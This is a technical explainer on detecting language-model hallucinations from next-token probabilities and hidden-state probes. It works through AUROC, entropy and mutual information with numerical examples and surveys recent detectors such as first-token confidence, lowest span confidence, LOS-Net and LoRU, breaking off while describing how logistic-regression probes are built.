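# Detecting hallucinations from next-token confidence and activations, with mutual information as the measure

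## What counts as a hallucination and how a detector is scored

A hallucination is content generated by a language model that is false or that isn't supported by the source the model was given. A large language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it picks one. This procedure doesn't check whether the text is true, so the model can write fluent sentences that are false.

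A hallucination detector gives each answer a score, which should be higher for hallucinated answers than for correct ones. Some detectors search the web or consult a second model. Others use the token probabilities and activations that the model produces as it writes. Activations are all the internal values the network computes on the way to those probabilities. To test how well these signals distinguish hallucinated answers from correct ones, researchers need answers that are already labelled, and they don't all use the same criteria for labelling them.

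### False answers and unsupported ones

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to any part of a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. Once people began asking models questions without supplying a document, the word also came to cover false statements about the world.

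Two of their examples show the difference between faithfulness errors and factual errors. In the first, a news article reports that a company's revenue of 2.1 billion dollars missed analysts' expectations, but the model's summary says the company exceeded them. This is a faithfulness error, a hallucination judged against a supplied source. A reader can spot it by checking the article, without knowing anything else about the company. In the second, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model answers Haruki Murakami when the winner was Jon Fosse. This is a factual error because the model was given no source, so checking the answer requires the record of the prize. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, but also counts ignored instructions and faulty logic as faithfulness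 errors.

The two standards can classify the same sentence differently. Suppose the prompt says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and the model, asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Liu and colleagues point out that a summarization researcher might count this as a hallucination and a question-answering researcher might not. They propose that evaluators always state what they treat as true, how much of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict.

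*HalluLens*, a benchmark by Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), would restrict the word "hallucination" to output that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data. For example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 might be asked in late 2024 for the latest Summer Olympics and answer Tokyo. The answer is false but consistent with the training data, so *HalluLens* classes it as a problem of factuality and not a hallucination. The broader definition used above counts it as a hallucination. The narrow definition is hard to apply because outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, and Bang and colleagues have to use Wikipedia as a stand-in. *HalluLens* also changes the meaning of "extrinsic" hallucination from a statement that nobody could verify from the source to one that is inconsistent with the training data.

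### Who supplies the label

Human annotators are the most direct source of hallucination labels. In RAGTruth, a dataset of answers written from supplied documents, people marked each stretch of text that conflicted with the document or lacked support in it. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) labeled a whole response as hallucinated if it contained any marked stretch. The responses average 194 tokens, so most of the tokens in a response labeled as hallucinated may be supported by the document.

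Answer matching takes less work. *NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) searched models' replies to questions from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, for any of the accepted answers. Replies without a match went to a judging model, which can recognise a right answer in unexpected wording. On 10,000 test questions, this procedure labelled 2,254 of Llama-3-8B's answers as hallucinated, 2,778 of Mistral-7B's and 3,367 of Qwen2.5-7B's.

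Other studies leave the labelling entirely to a judging model. In *HALP* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, GPT-4 assigned the labels, and three experts independently labelled 200 examples as a check. GPT-4 agreed with their consensus on 97% of cases. This supports using GPT-4's labels for that material, but the agreement may not hold for a different judge or subject.

Refusals and long answers need their own rules. Derogar Odolou and colleagues dropped refusals from the data, while *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-examination of published detectors, counts them as hallucinations. For long biographical or encyclopedic answers, Agnimo and colleagues had a model split each answer into separate claims, scored how many were supported and how much they covered, and labeled the answer an error if the combined score fell below 0.5. The same detector and model can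 therefore get different results in two papers.

### From hidden state to next-token distribution

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the computation that all these detectors tap. The network first looks up a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, for the current token. It then passes the vector through a stack of layers. The vector that it holds for one token after one layer is that token's hidden state. Each layer adds two contributions to it, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) condenses into one line, with ℓ as the number of the layer:

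h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part processes each token separately and contains the neurons. It multiplies the token's hidden state by a matrix to get a long list of values, then applies a nonlinear function to each value to get the activation of one neuron. Each neuron also has a fixed output vector. The feed-forward part multiplies each neuron's output vector by its activation, sums the results and adds the total to the hidden state.

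Recent models use a gated version, in which the network computes two numbers per neuron, a gate g and a value u. Derogar Odolou and colleagues give the activation as

z = SiLU(g) × u

where SiLU is a smooth function that stays close to zero for strongly negative g and close to g itself for large positive g. A strongly negative gate thus all but switches the neuron off.

After the last layer the network normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for each item in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

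pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

These probabilities form the next-token distribution. For the Nobel question, suppose the vocabulary held only three first names, with logits of 4 for "Haruki", 2 for "Jon" and 1 for "Annie". Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often after dividing the logits by a temperature, which sharpens or flattens the distribution. The chosen token is added to the text and the process repeats. In this invented example, the model begins a false answer with 84% confidence, because the distribution describes what the model is likely to write, not necessarily what is true.

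### Where a detector can read, and with what access

The earliest useful point is the last token of the prompt, when the network has processed the whole question but generated none of the answer. Both *NeuroActiSep* and *HALP* test detectors that read activations there. A detector can also read hidden states or neurons at each token of the answer, or use only the next-token distribution at each step. Or it can compare finished texts, such as several answers to the same question, without using activations or probabilities.

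Kang and colleagues divide the access a detector needs into three levels. Black-box access provides only text, gray-box access adds token probabilities or logits, and white-box access adds hidden states, neuron activations and attention weights. In practice, white-box access means running the model on one's own hardware. Agnimo and colleagues use "white-box" for both of the last two levels, so a method described as white-box may need activations or only probabilities.

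Anyone with a model's weights can also compute token probabilities after a response has been generated. RAGTruth does not include these probabilities, so Agnimo and colleagues ran each stored response back through the model that wrote it and recorded the probability of every token. They could do this for only three of the dataset's six models, which were small and had open weights.

Commercial services give less access to log probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred models, returned log probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most probable tokens. Such a list usually includes the chosen token, but it omits the rest of the vocabulary, so it does not give the exact spread of the whole distribution. Newer models may offer less. According to *Create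 chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for its chat interface, parameter support varies by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. A contributor to *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's user forum, quotes the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." On Google's forum, the user who opened *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* reported getting no log probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, though Gemini 2.5 Flash had returned them. These forum posts are users' reports, and the companies may change what they offer, but such limits help explain why so much of the research uses open-weight models of around 7 to 13 billion parameters.

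### AUROC, and what accuracy hides

Consider a crude detector that flags an answer whenever the model's confidence falls below some cutoff. Someone tries it on 100 hallucinated and 100 correct answers:

| | Flag fires | Flag silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Correct | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of hallucinations caught against the share of correct answers wrongly flagged, as the detector's cutoff changes. The area is the chance that the detector scores a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

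The table gives 100 × 100 = 10,000 such pairs. In 70 × 80 = 5,600 of them, the detector flags only the hallucinated answer, which is the right order. In 30 × 20 = 600, it flags only the correct answer. The other 3,800 are ties, which count as half each and contribute 1,900. The AUROC is therefore (5,600 + 1,900) / 10,000 = 0.75.

Accuracy, the share of answers that the detector classifies correctly, is also 75% here, but only because half the answers are hallucinated. Real hallucination rates vary widely, from 5.85% to 46.9% across the eight application domains in *HALP*. In the domain with the lowest rate, a detector that never flags anything is 94.15% accurate but catches no hallucinations. If the flag from the table is applied to 1,000 answers, 60 of them hallucinated, it catches 42 of the 60 and wrongly flags 188 of the 940 correct ones, for an accuracy of 79.4%. A detector that never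 flags anything would be 94% accurate on the same answers, but its AUROC would be 0.5, while the flag's is still 0.75.

The *HALP* figures show the same thing with a real detector. Its AUROC is 0.713 in the domain where 5.85% of answers are hallucinated and 0.863 in one where 7.14% are, but a detector that never flagged anything would be slightly more accurate in the first domain (94.15% against 92.86%). In the domain where almost half the answers are hallucinated, the real detector's AUROC is 0.456, a little worse than guessing.

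AUROC can be high even when most flagged answers are correct. The flag picks out 230 of the 1,000 answers, but only 42 of those, about 18%, are hallucinated, so a person who checks them all will spend most of the time on correct answers. For this reason Agnimo and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve, or AUPRC. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are errors, and recall is the share of all errors that the detector flags. An uninformative detector scores an AUPRC equal to the error rate, so a value of 0.3 is no better than chance where 30% of answers are wrong but well above chance where 5% are. Both AUROC and AUPRC are unreliable when the labels are wrong. In *The Illusion of Progress*, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584 when a judging model's labels replaced labels based on word overlap.

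### Entropy and mutual information

AUROC ranks answers by a single score. Mutual information asks a more general question, namely how much one variable reveals about another, and it builds on entropy. For a variable Y that takes the value y with probability p(y), Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, give Shannon's formula, which with logarithms to base 2 yields bits:

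H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The three-name distribution above has an entropy of about 0.76 bits; three equally likely names would have 1.58. Huang and colleagues reserve "confidence" for the probability of one output and "uncertainty" for the spread of the whole distribution. Detectors use both, and "token confidence" can refer to any score computed from next-token distributions.

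The same formula applies to the label. With 100 hallucinated and 100 correct answers, the entropy of the label Y is exactly 1 bit. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the flag F reduces it:

I(Y; F) = H(Y) − H(Y | F)

The flag fires on 90 answers, 70 of them hallucinated, and among those the label has an entropy of about 0.76 bits. It does not fire on the other 110, 30 of them hallucinated, and among those the entropy is about 0.85 bits. Weighting the two groups by size gives the remaining entropy, H(Y | F) ≈ 0.45 × 0.76 + 0.55 × 0.85 ≈ 0.81 bits. The label's entropy was 1 bit without the flag, so the flag carries about 0.19 bits of information about it. This detector has an AUROC of 0.75 but leaves about four-fifths of the uncertainty in place.

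Inverting a flag does not change its mutual information with the label. A flag that fired on the other 110 answers would also carry 0.19 bits, but its AUROC would be 0.25. Unlike AUROC, mutual information also depends on how common hallucinations are. Among the 1,000 answers with 60 hallucinations, the label has only about 0.33 bits of entropy, and the same flag removes about 0.05 bits of that. Figures in bits from datasets with different error rates are therefore not directly comparable.

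The conditional form measures what a second signal adds. Let A be the verdict of a probe, a small classifier trained on activations:

I(Y; A | F) = H(Y | F) − H(Y | F, A)

If the probe fires on the same 90 answers as the flag, it carries 0.19 bits by itself but adds nothing to the flag. If it perfectly separates hallucinations from correct answers among the 110 unflagged answers and gives no information about the 90 flagged ones, it adds about 0.46 bits. Both calculations assume that the probabilities are known. They are unknown when the probe reads thousands of continuous activations, so researchers often measure usable information instead, which is the part that a given family of classifiers can extract.

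Mutual information has four uses in research on hallucinations, which come from largely separate lines of work. The first is to choose which activation features, such as neurons, a detector should read, by measuring the mutual information between each feature and the error label. The second, found in work on summarization and translation, is a pointwise version that compares a token's probability with and without the source. It shows how far the answer depends on the source and needs no error label. The third applies to repeated answers to one question. Kang and colleagues describe an estimator that measures how strongly these answers depend on one another, and they treat that dependence as a sign that the model lacks knowledge. The fourth is conditional mutual information, which measures how much information activations add about errors once token confidence is known. A high value between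 source and answer suggests that the answer is grounded, but a high value between repeated answers is a sign of possible hallucination.

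## Confidence in the next token

With gray-box access, a detector can score a single answer from its next-token distributions with almost no extra computation. Such scores rely on the fact that models tend to be less certain of the next token when they are about to write something false. This holds only on average, and much recent work is about where in an answer to look for the uncertainty.

### The basic scores

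The simplest score is the chosen-token probability, p_t, which the model gave to the token it wrote at step t. For a whole answer of T tokens, one could multiply these probabilities, but the product shrinks with every token, and long answers would look doubtful merely for being long. The usual remedy is to average the logarithms:

mean log-probability = (1/T) Σ_t log p_t

perplexity = exp(−mean log-probability)

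Perplexity is 1 if the model gave every token a probability of 1, and 2 if it gave every token a probability of 0.5. Perplexity always falls as mean log-probability rises, so the two scores rank answers identically and have the same AUROC.

Token entropy takes in the whole distribution at step t, with v running over the vocabulary:

h_t = −Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v)

Most papers on these scores use natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). A detector can use the mean or maximum of h_t over the answer. The last basic score, minimum probability, is the smallest p_t in the answer.

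Averaging can hide a short error in a long answer. Suppose an answer has 50 tokens, and the model gave 48 of them a probability of 0.95 and the two that state a wrong date a probability of 0.1. Its perplexity is about 1.15. A second answer is correct but less predictably worded, with a probability of 0.85 for every token, and its perplexity is about 1.18. Perplexity therefore ranks the correct answer as riskier. Minimum probability ranks this pair correctly (0.1 against 0.85), but it would also flag a correct answer that contains a rare surname.

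*Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from RAGTruth. Asked how Vietnam and India differ, a model wrote that France had opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War. The source passages said that India had opposed American involvement. Perplexity ranked the answer at the 39.5th percentile of risk, so most answers of the same type looked riskier. Across 899 RAGTruth answers from two Llama-2 models, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.473 and minimum probability had one of 0.428, both worse than guessing.

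### First-token confidence

Short factual answers avoid much of this problem because their first word often settles which answer the model will give. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, use only the distribution at that point. The model writes one answer by greedy decoding, and the procedure has three steps:

1. Find the first token with content, skipping spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:".
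2. Take the 100 most probable tokens at that position and rescale their probabilities so that they sum to 1.
3. Compute the entropy H of the rescaled distribution, divide it by log 100, which is the entropy of 100 equally likely tokens, and subtract the result from 1.

first-token confidence = 1 − H / log 100

The score is 1 when one token has all the probability and 0 when all 100 are equally likely. If the model is evenly split between two names, the entropy H is log 2 = 0.693 nats. Log 100 is 4.605 nats, so the score is 1 − 0.693/4.605 ≈ 0.85. An even split among ten names still scores 0.5. A score of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean the model is 85% sure of its answer, so anyone who wants to flag answers has to fit the cutoff on labelled examples from the same domain. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so the compressed scale doesn't affect it.

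Entropy also measures uncertainty over tokens rather than meanings. If a model splits its probability between "NYC" and "New" as the first token of an answer, its confidence score drops even though both tokens begin the name of the same city. A model may also give "John" a high probability when its probability is split between John Adams and John Quincy Adams as the full answer.

Gabriel and Wang compared the score with agreement among sampled answers. For each question, they sampled ten more answers at a temperature of 0.7 and used a separate language model to group the answers by meaning, as in semantic entropy. The agreement score was the share of the ten in the same group as the greedy answer. They tested both scores on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from PopQA, another set of short factual questions. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge correctness.

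| Questions | Model | Correct answers | AUROC, first token | AUROC, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 27% | 0.887 | 0.874 |
| PopQA | Mistral-7B | 25% | 0.842 | 0.775 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 0.895 | 0.867 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 0.794 | 0.778 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 62% | 0.727 | 0.724 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 52% | 0.772 | 0.741 |

The average score is 0.820 for first-token confidence, 0.793 for agreement, and 0.700 for confidence the models stated as a number from 0 to 100. First-token confidence scores higher than agreement in every row, but the difference is statistically significant in only three of the six, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two as matching. Ties may explain part of the difference. Agreement is a share of ten samples and can take only eleven values, so many pairs of answers tie and count half, whereas entropy is continuous.

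The two scores also overlap heavily, with an average correlation of 0.67. A classifier that used both had an AUROC only 0.021 higher on average than first-token confidence alone. For short factual questions, the first-token distribution therefore contains most of the information about errors that ten extra answers provide, and generating it takes about one eleventh of the computation.

It is less clear whether the first-token score beats other low-compute scores, because the comparison did not include mean log-probability. The comparison also covered only English questions answered from memory, by three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with the number of retained tokens fixed at 100. On TriviaQA, the score still correlated slightly with answer length for Llama and Mistral after controlling for correctness. Gabriel and Wang do not expect the score to catch falsehoods that the model states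 with high confidence, or to work on long answers.

### Where a hallucination starts

A long answer may be accurate for several sentences before it goes wrong, so its first token is little help in detecting a later error. The equivalent position in a long answer is the first token of the hallucination. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) tested how easy that token is to detect. They recomputed the logits for every token in the RAGTruth answers of Mistral-7B and three Llama-2 models (7B, 13B and 70B), and grouped the tokens in each marked hallucination by position. They then measured how well entropy and other scores separated each group from the tokens outside the marked hallucinations.

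Entropy had an AUROC close to 0.8 on the first token of a span in all four models. On later tokens, every score tested had an AUROC barely above 0.5. The median span was six to eight tokens long, so the scores are little better than chance for most of a typical span.

Each next-token distribution is conditional on the text so far, including any mistake in it. A model asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature may split its probability between "Haruki" and "Jon". Once it has written "Haruki", "Murakami" is almost certain to follow, so the entropy at that token is close to zero even though the token is part of the false answer. This is a further problem for averaging entropy over a long response, because a hallucinated span may raise the entropy of only one token.

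The 0.8 may overstate how useful the signal is. The start of any name or claim is harder to predict than the rest of it, whether or not it is true, and most of the supported tokens in the comparison presumably continue a phrase. Snel and Oh compared supported tokens by their position in the response, which doesn't rule out this explanation. In *LoRU*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked at questions that require several linked facts and found the places where a model first stated a correct intermediate answer. Entropy at the first token of those answers was typically 1.8 to 3.4 times the median for the response, depending on the model, which suggests that high entropy can mark the start of a correct claim as well as the start of an error.

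The signal also varied widely between responses. Snel and Oh pooled all types of hallucination and did not build a working detector, so the AUROC describes the tokens and is of little use for estimating how many false alarms a user would see.

### What the previous label reveals

If a detector can recognize only the start of a hallucinated span, it needs some way to carry that evidence forward to later words. Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, measured how strongly a word's label depends on the label of the word before it. When RAGTruth's marked spans are converted to word-level labels, 5.6% of words are hallucinated. The probability that a word is hallucinated is 0.902 if the previous word is hallucinated and 0.006 if the previous word is supported.

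These rates give the entropy of the label directly. Without any context, a label with a 5.6% rate has an entropy of about 0.31 bits. After a hallucinated word, the entropy of the next label is 0.46 bits, and after a supported word it is 0.05 bits. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the remaining entropy is

0.056 × 0.46 + 0.944 × 0.05 ≈ 0.08 bits

Knowing the previous label thus removes about 0.24 of the 0.31 bits, or 76%, the share Itkin reports. This reduction is the mutual information between two neighbouring labels. None of the four uses of mutual information described earlier compares one label with another.

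A detector never sees the true label of the previous word, so it can't gain the full 0.24 bits. Help is most needed on words that follow a supported word, which account for about two thirds of the remaining 0.08 bits. There, the detector has to judge whether a new hallucination is starting. Snel and Oh also found entropy most informative at this position. A detector that reads the sequence could use confidence to spot a likely start, then keep its hallucination estimate high over the confident words that follow.

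Itkin's detector also reads sequences, but from different signals. Its 33 features per word cover overlap with the source document, a separate model's judgement of whether the source supports the sentence, and the word's probability under TinyLlama, a small outside model. None of them is the confidence of the model that wrote the answer. A logistic regression that scored each word separately had an AUROC of 0.730. A larger network that also scored words separately reached 0.765, and a recurrent network of about the same size that read the whole sequence reached 0.840.

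That last gain supports reading words together, but it doesn't show how well the generator's own confidence would work in the same role. The recurrent network scored 0.832 with the text features alone in a single run, against 0.845 with all the signals, so the outside model's probabilities added very little. The network also reads in both directions and needs the finished answer, so it can't stop a hallucination as it starts. Hallucinated words are rare enough that a high AUROC still leaves many false alarms. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector, was only about 0.24.

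### Lowest span confidence

Qiao and colleagues look for a compromise between averaging everything and trusting a single token. Their score, lowest span confidence, works on pairs of neighbouring words:

1. Join the tokens back into words and average the token probabilities within each word.
2. Average the results for each pair of neighbouring words.
3. Take the lowest pair average in the answer, C, and report −log C as the risk.

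Suppose one answer contains two neighbouring words with confidences of 0.2 and 0.3. The pair averages 0.25, for a risk of 1.39. Another answer contains one word at 0.05 between two words at 0.95. Its lowest pair averages 0.5, for a risk of 0.69. Minimum probability would rank the second answer as riskier, but lowest span confidence ranks the first as riskier because its low confidence extends over two words.

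In the answer about France and India, the pair of words with the lowest confidence was "opposed Indian", which was in the span that annotators had marked. Its risk was 5.89, at the 99.9th percentile. That corresponds to an average probability of about 0.003, so the model must have assigned both words a very low probability.

Averaging the confidence of word pairs also limits the method. If one word in a pair has a confidence close to 1, the average can't fall much below 0.5, however improbable the other word is. A false name with a doubtful first word and a near-certain second one therefore never scores much above 0.69. Snel and Oh describe this pattern, and lowest span confidence is poorly suited to it unless the word before the name is also doubtful. Geometric and harmonic means give more weight to the lower value, but with them the AUROC on RAGTruth fell from 0.587 to below 0.39, because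 long answers contain many isolated improbable words that are harmless.

The main question-answering test of lowest span confidence used Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B on the Natural Questions, TriviaQA, SQuAD and CoQA datasets. With correctness labels based on similarity of meaning to a reference answer, lowest span confidence had an average AUROC of 0.799, which was 0.178 above perplexity and 0.047 above minimum probability. But minimum probability did better for Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, scoring 0.797 against 0.773.

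Some of lowest span confidence's advantage over perplexity may come from answer length. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.323 for Llama-2-7B, and lowest span confidence 0.835. An AUROC so far below 0.5 means that answers with low perplexity were more often labelled wrong. An answer is labelled correct only if it is very similar to a short reference answer, so a correct but wordy reply can be labelled wrong. Wordy replies contain many predictable words, which lower their perplexity, and many pairs, which make a low minimum more likely. Both effects would favour lowest span confidence.

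Results with human labels are more modest. On the 899 RAGTruth answers, lowest span confidence had an AUROC of 0.587, compared with 0.473 for perplexity and 0.5 for guessing. On FELM, a set of 847 open-ended responses that people checked for factual errors, lowest span confidence averaged 0.596 across five subject areas, against 0.573 for perplexity. Two scores that used the full next-token distribution did better on FELM, at 0.649 and 0.632.

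Qiao and colleagues also tested whether a cutoff fitted on one question-answering dataset works on another. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of errors caught and the share of correct answers passed. Guessing scores 50%. Over 96 transfers, lowest span confidence averaged 69.3%, minimum probability 64.3%, and semantic entropy, which requires generating several answers, 64.5%.

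### The shape of the entropy distribution

Another method uses the whole distribution of token entropies in an answer, which an average discards. Two answers can have the same mean entropy even though the model was mildly uncertain throughout one and certain except at a few points in the other. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences are related to hallucination in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*. They ran ten models, from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4.1, on eight question-answering datasets, collected 500 responses for each combination, and used GPT-4.1-nano to label them.

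For each combination, they pooled the token entropies of correct and hallucinated answers separately and compared the two cumulative distributions, which give the share of tokens at or below each entropy value. The distributions differed significantly in 72 of the 80 combinations. After they removed the difference in means, the distributions differed in all 80, so the shape carries information beyond the mean. But the differences are small. The largest gap between the two curves was typically 0.10, and with thousands of pooled tokens, even a slight gap is statistically significant.

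Their detector, the Calibrated Entropy Score, uses a reference distribution F₀, the cumulative distribution of token entropies in correct answers. It combines the mean entropy of a new answer with its maximum:

score = √( F₀(mean entropy) × F₀(maximum entropy) )

If an answer's mean entropy is higher than the entropy of 70% of the reference tokens, and its maximum entropy is higher than that of 99% of them, the score is √(0.70 × 0.99) ≈ 0.83. Including the maximum recovers some of the local evidence that is lost in the mean. An unsupervised version builds the reference distribution F₀ from all answers, right and wrong, and works about as well when hallucinations are a minority.

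The score improves little on perplexity. With Llama-3-8B, the unsupervised version had an AUROC of 0.627 against perplexity's 0.606 on DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, and 0.719 against 0.727 on TriviaQA. With GPT-4o-mini, it had 0.621 against 0.601 on DROP and 0.636 against 0.622 on TriviaQA. For both models, the new score was ahead on five of the eight datasets, never by more than about 0.02. Villani and colleagues also built the reference distribution from the same 500 responses on which they measured AUROC, so performance on new answers may be slightly lower.

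The paper proves that the detector's error rates fall exponentially as answers get longer, assuming that the entropies in an answer are independent draws from one distribution. Text meets this assumption only approximately, since uncertainty at one token is related to uncertainty at the next. Answers of fewer than ten tokens have too few entropies to compare with a distribution, so the detector can't handle many of the short answers that first-token confidence is suited to.

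### Learning from whole distributions

All the scores so far are fixed formulas that reduce each step to one number. In *Beyond Next Token Probabilities*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2026) train a detector on the distributions themselves, because the same chosen-token probability can occur in very different distributions. A token with a probability of 0.5 may have one alternative, also at 0.5, which gives an entropy of 1 bit, or fifty alternatives at 0.01 each, which gives about 3.8 bits. Similarly, a token with a probability of 0.1 may be the model's top choice in a flat distribution or an unlikely choice in a peaked one.

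The detector, LOS-Net, sorts the probabilities at each step from highest to lowest and keeps the top 1,000. It adds the probability and rank of the token the model chose. A small transformer with about a million parameters then processes the whole sequence and gives the answer one score. Sorting removes the identity of the tokens, so the same network can work with models that have different vocabularies. Unlike the fixed formulas, it needs labelled answers for training.

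Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested it on HotpotQA questions that require combining several facts, IMDB film reviews that the model had to classify as positive or negative, and questions about film roles. The middle column below shows results for the better of two trained detectors that used only the probability and rank of the chosen tokens.

| Model and dataset | Best fixed probability formula | Trained on chosen tokens only | LOS-Net |
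|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 0.630 | 0.697 | 0.729 |
| Mistral-7B, IMDB | 0.570 | 0.907 | 0.947 |
| Mistral-7B, film roles | 0.660 | 0.679 | 0.722 |
| Llama-3-8B, HotpotQA | 0.670 | 0.667 | 0.726 |
| Llama-3-8B, IMDB | 0.730 | 0.887 | 0.906 |
| Llama-3-8B, film roles | 0.750 | 0.759 | 0.774 |

Using the rest of the distribution raises the AUROC by 0.015 to 0.059. Training accounts for most of the improvement on IMDB, very little of it on the film questions, and none of it for Llama on HotpotQA. LOS-Net also beat semantic entropy in all six cases.

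LOS-Net doesn't need much of the next-token distribution. For Mistral on HotpotQA, the ten most probable tokens held more than 99% of the probability. LOS-Net had an AUROC of 0.718 with only those ten and 0.729 with 1,000. Services that return only the top 20 log probabilities could therefore support such a detector.

The trained network is fairly specific to its training data. It did not beat the simple probability formulas when applied unchanged to a new model or dataset, so a fixed formula is safer when no labelled answers are available. After further training on labelled answers from the new setting, the network beat the formulas in 15 of 18 transfers between models and 15 of 18 between datasets.

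### Uncertainty relative to recent tokens

LoRU (local relative uncertainty) is a training-free method for long chains of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues first checked whether a given level of uncertainty means the same thing everywhere in a response. They built 1,042 two-step chains from MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that depend on linked facts, and had Llama-3.1-8B answer the second step. They then scored the same second answer twice, once after the earlier reasoning and once by itself. The model was more confident with the earlier reasoning in 63.7% of chains. The shift after a wrong first answer was not reliably different from the shift after a correct one, so earlier text can raise confidence even when it is false, as in a hallucinated span.

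They also found that the entropies of nearby tokens are related, but that the relation fades within a few tokens. A single cutoff for a whole response therefore compares tokens written in quite different conditions, so LoRU compares each token with its recent neighbours instead. It scores a token by the share of the previous 20 tokens that had lower uncertainty, counting each tie as half. A token with an entropy of 1 bit scores 1.0 if the previous 20 tokens each had 0.1 bits, and 0 if they each had 2 bits.

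The ranks decide which parts of the response count, and the original uncertainty values still supply the score. Zhang and colleagues tried three versions:

- ScanTop finds the run of five tokens with the highest average rank and averages their uncertainty.
- PartitionTop divides the response into blocks of 20 tokens, takes the highest-ranked token in each and averages those.
- WeightedAgg keeps all the tokens but gives more weight to sentences with high average ranks.

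The tests used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.8-27B on 90 competition mathematics problems, 458 four-step MuSiQue questions and 316 questions from DeepSearchQA, which normally require searching. The models answered without searching. Adding LoRU to existing uncertainty scores raised the AUROC in 76.9% of 65 combinations of model, dataset and score, with an average relative gain of 5.5%.

These figures count whichever version did best in each combination. A user would have to choose a version beforehand, and Zhang and colleagues give no rule for doing so. ScanTop sometimes made detection much worse. The most consistent result was for PartitionTop on MuSiQue, where it improved 14 of 15 combinations, though the original scores were very low. For Qwen3.5-4B, it raised the AUROC of mean log-probability from 0.481 to 0.528, so even the improved score barely distinguished right answers from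 wrong ones.

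## Probes that read hidden states

A language model computes next-token probabilities from its hidden states. A probe takes one of these hidden states and returns the probability that the answer is hallucinated. The probe leaves the language model unchanged and uses hidden states that the model computes anyway, so it adds very little computation. But it needs white-box access to the model and labelled answers for training.

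### Building a probe

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, trained ordinary probes on three Qwen3 models as a baseline for a more elaborate design. For TriviaQA, they went through these steps:

1. Have the model answer each question briefly.
2. Label an answer correct if it contains an accepted answer, and hallucinated otherwise.
3. Divide the questions into 10,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 17,944 for testing.
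4. Pick a token position, here the second-last token once the model has processed the whole answer, and record the hidden state there at each layer.
5. Fit a logistic regression to the training answers at each layer and keep the layer with the highest AUROC on the validation questions.
6. Measure AUROC on the test questions.

Many researchers also standardise the hidden states before fitting. They shift and rescale each coordinate so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training answers, which stops a few large coordinates from dominating. The logistic regression then computes

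probability of hallucination = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The hidden state h has around 4,000 coordinates in a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and w holds one weight per coordinate. A weighted sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. Fitting the probe means finding the weights that make the training labels most probable.

With thousands of weights and only a few thousand answers, a probe can easily fit noise. The usual protection is L2 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that a much stronger penalty than the common default raised a probe's average AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957. In their checks, probes trained on randomly assigned labels scored 0.500, so the procedure wasn't leaking test labels, and answer length alone scored at most 0.610.

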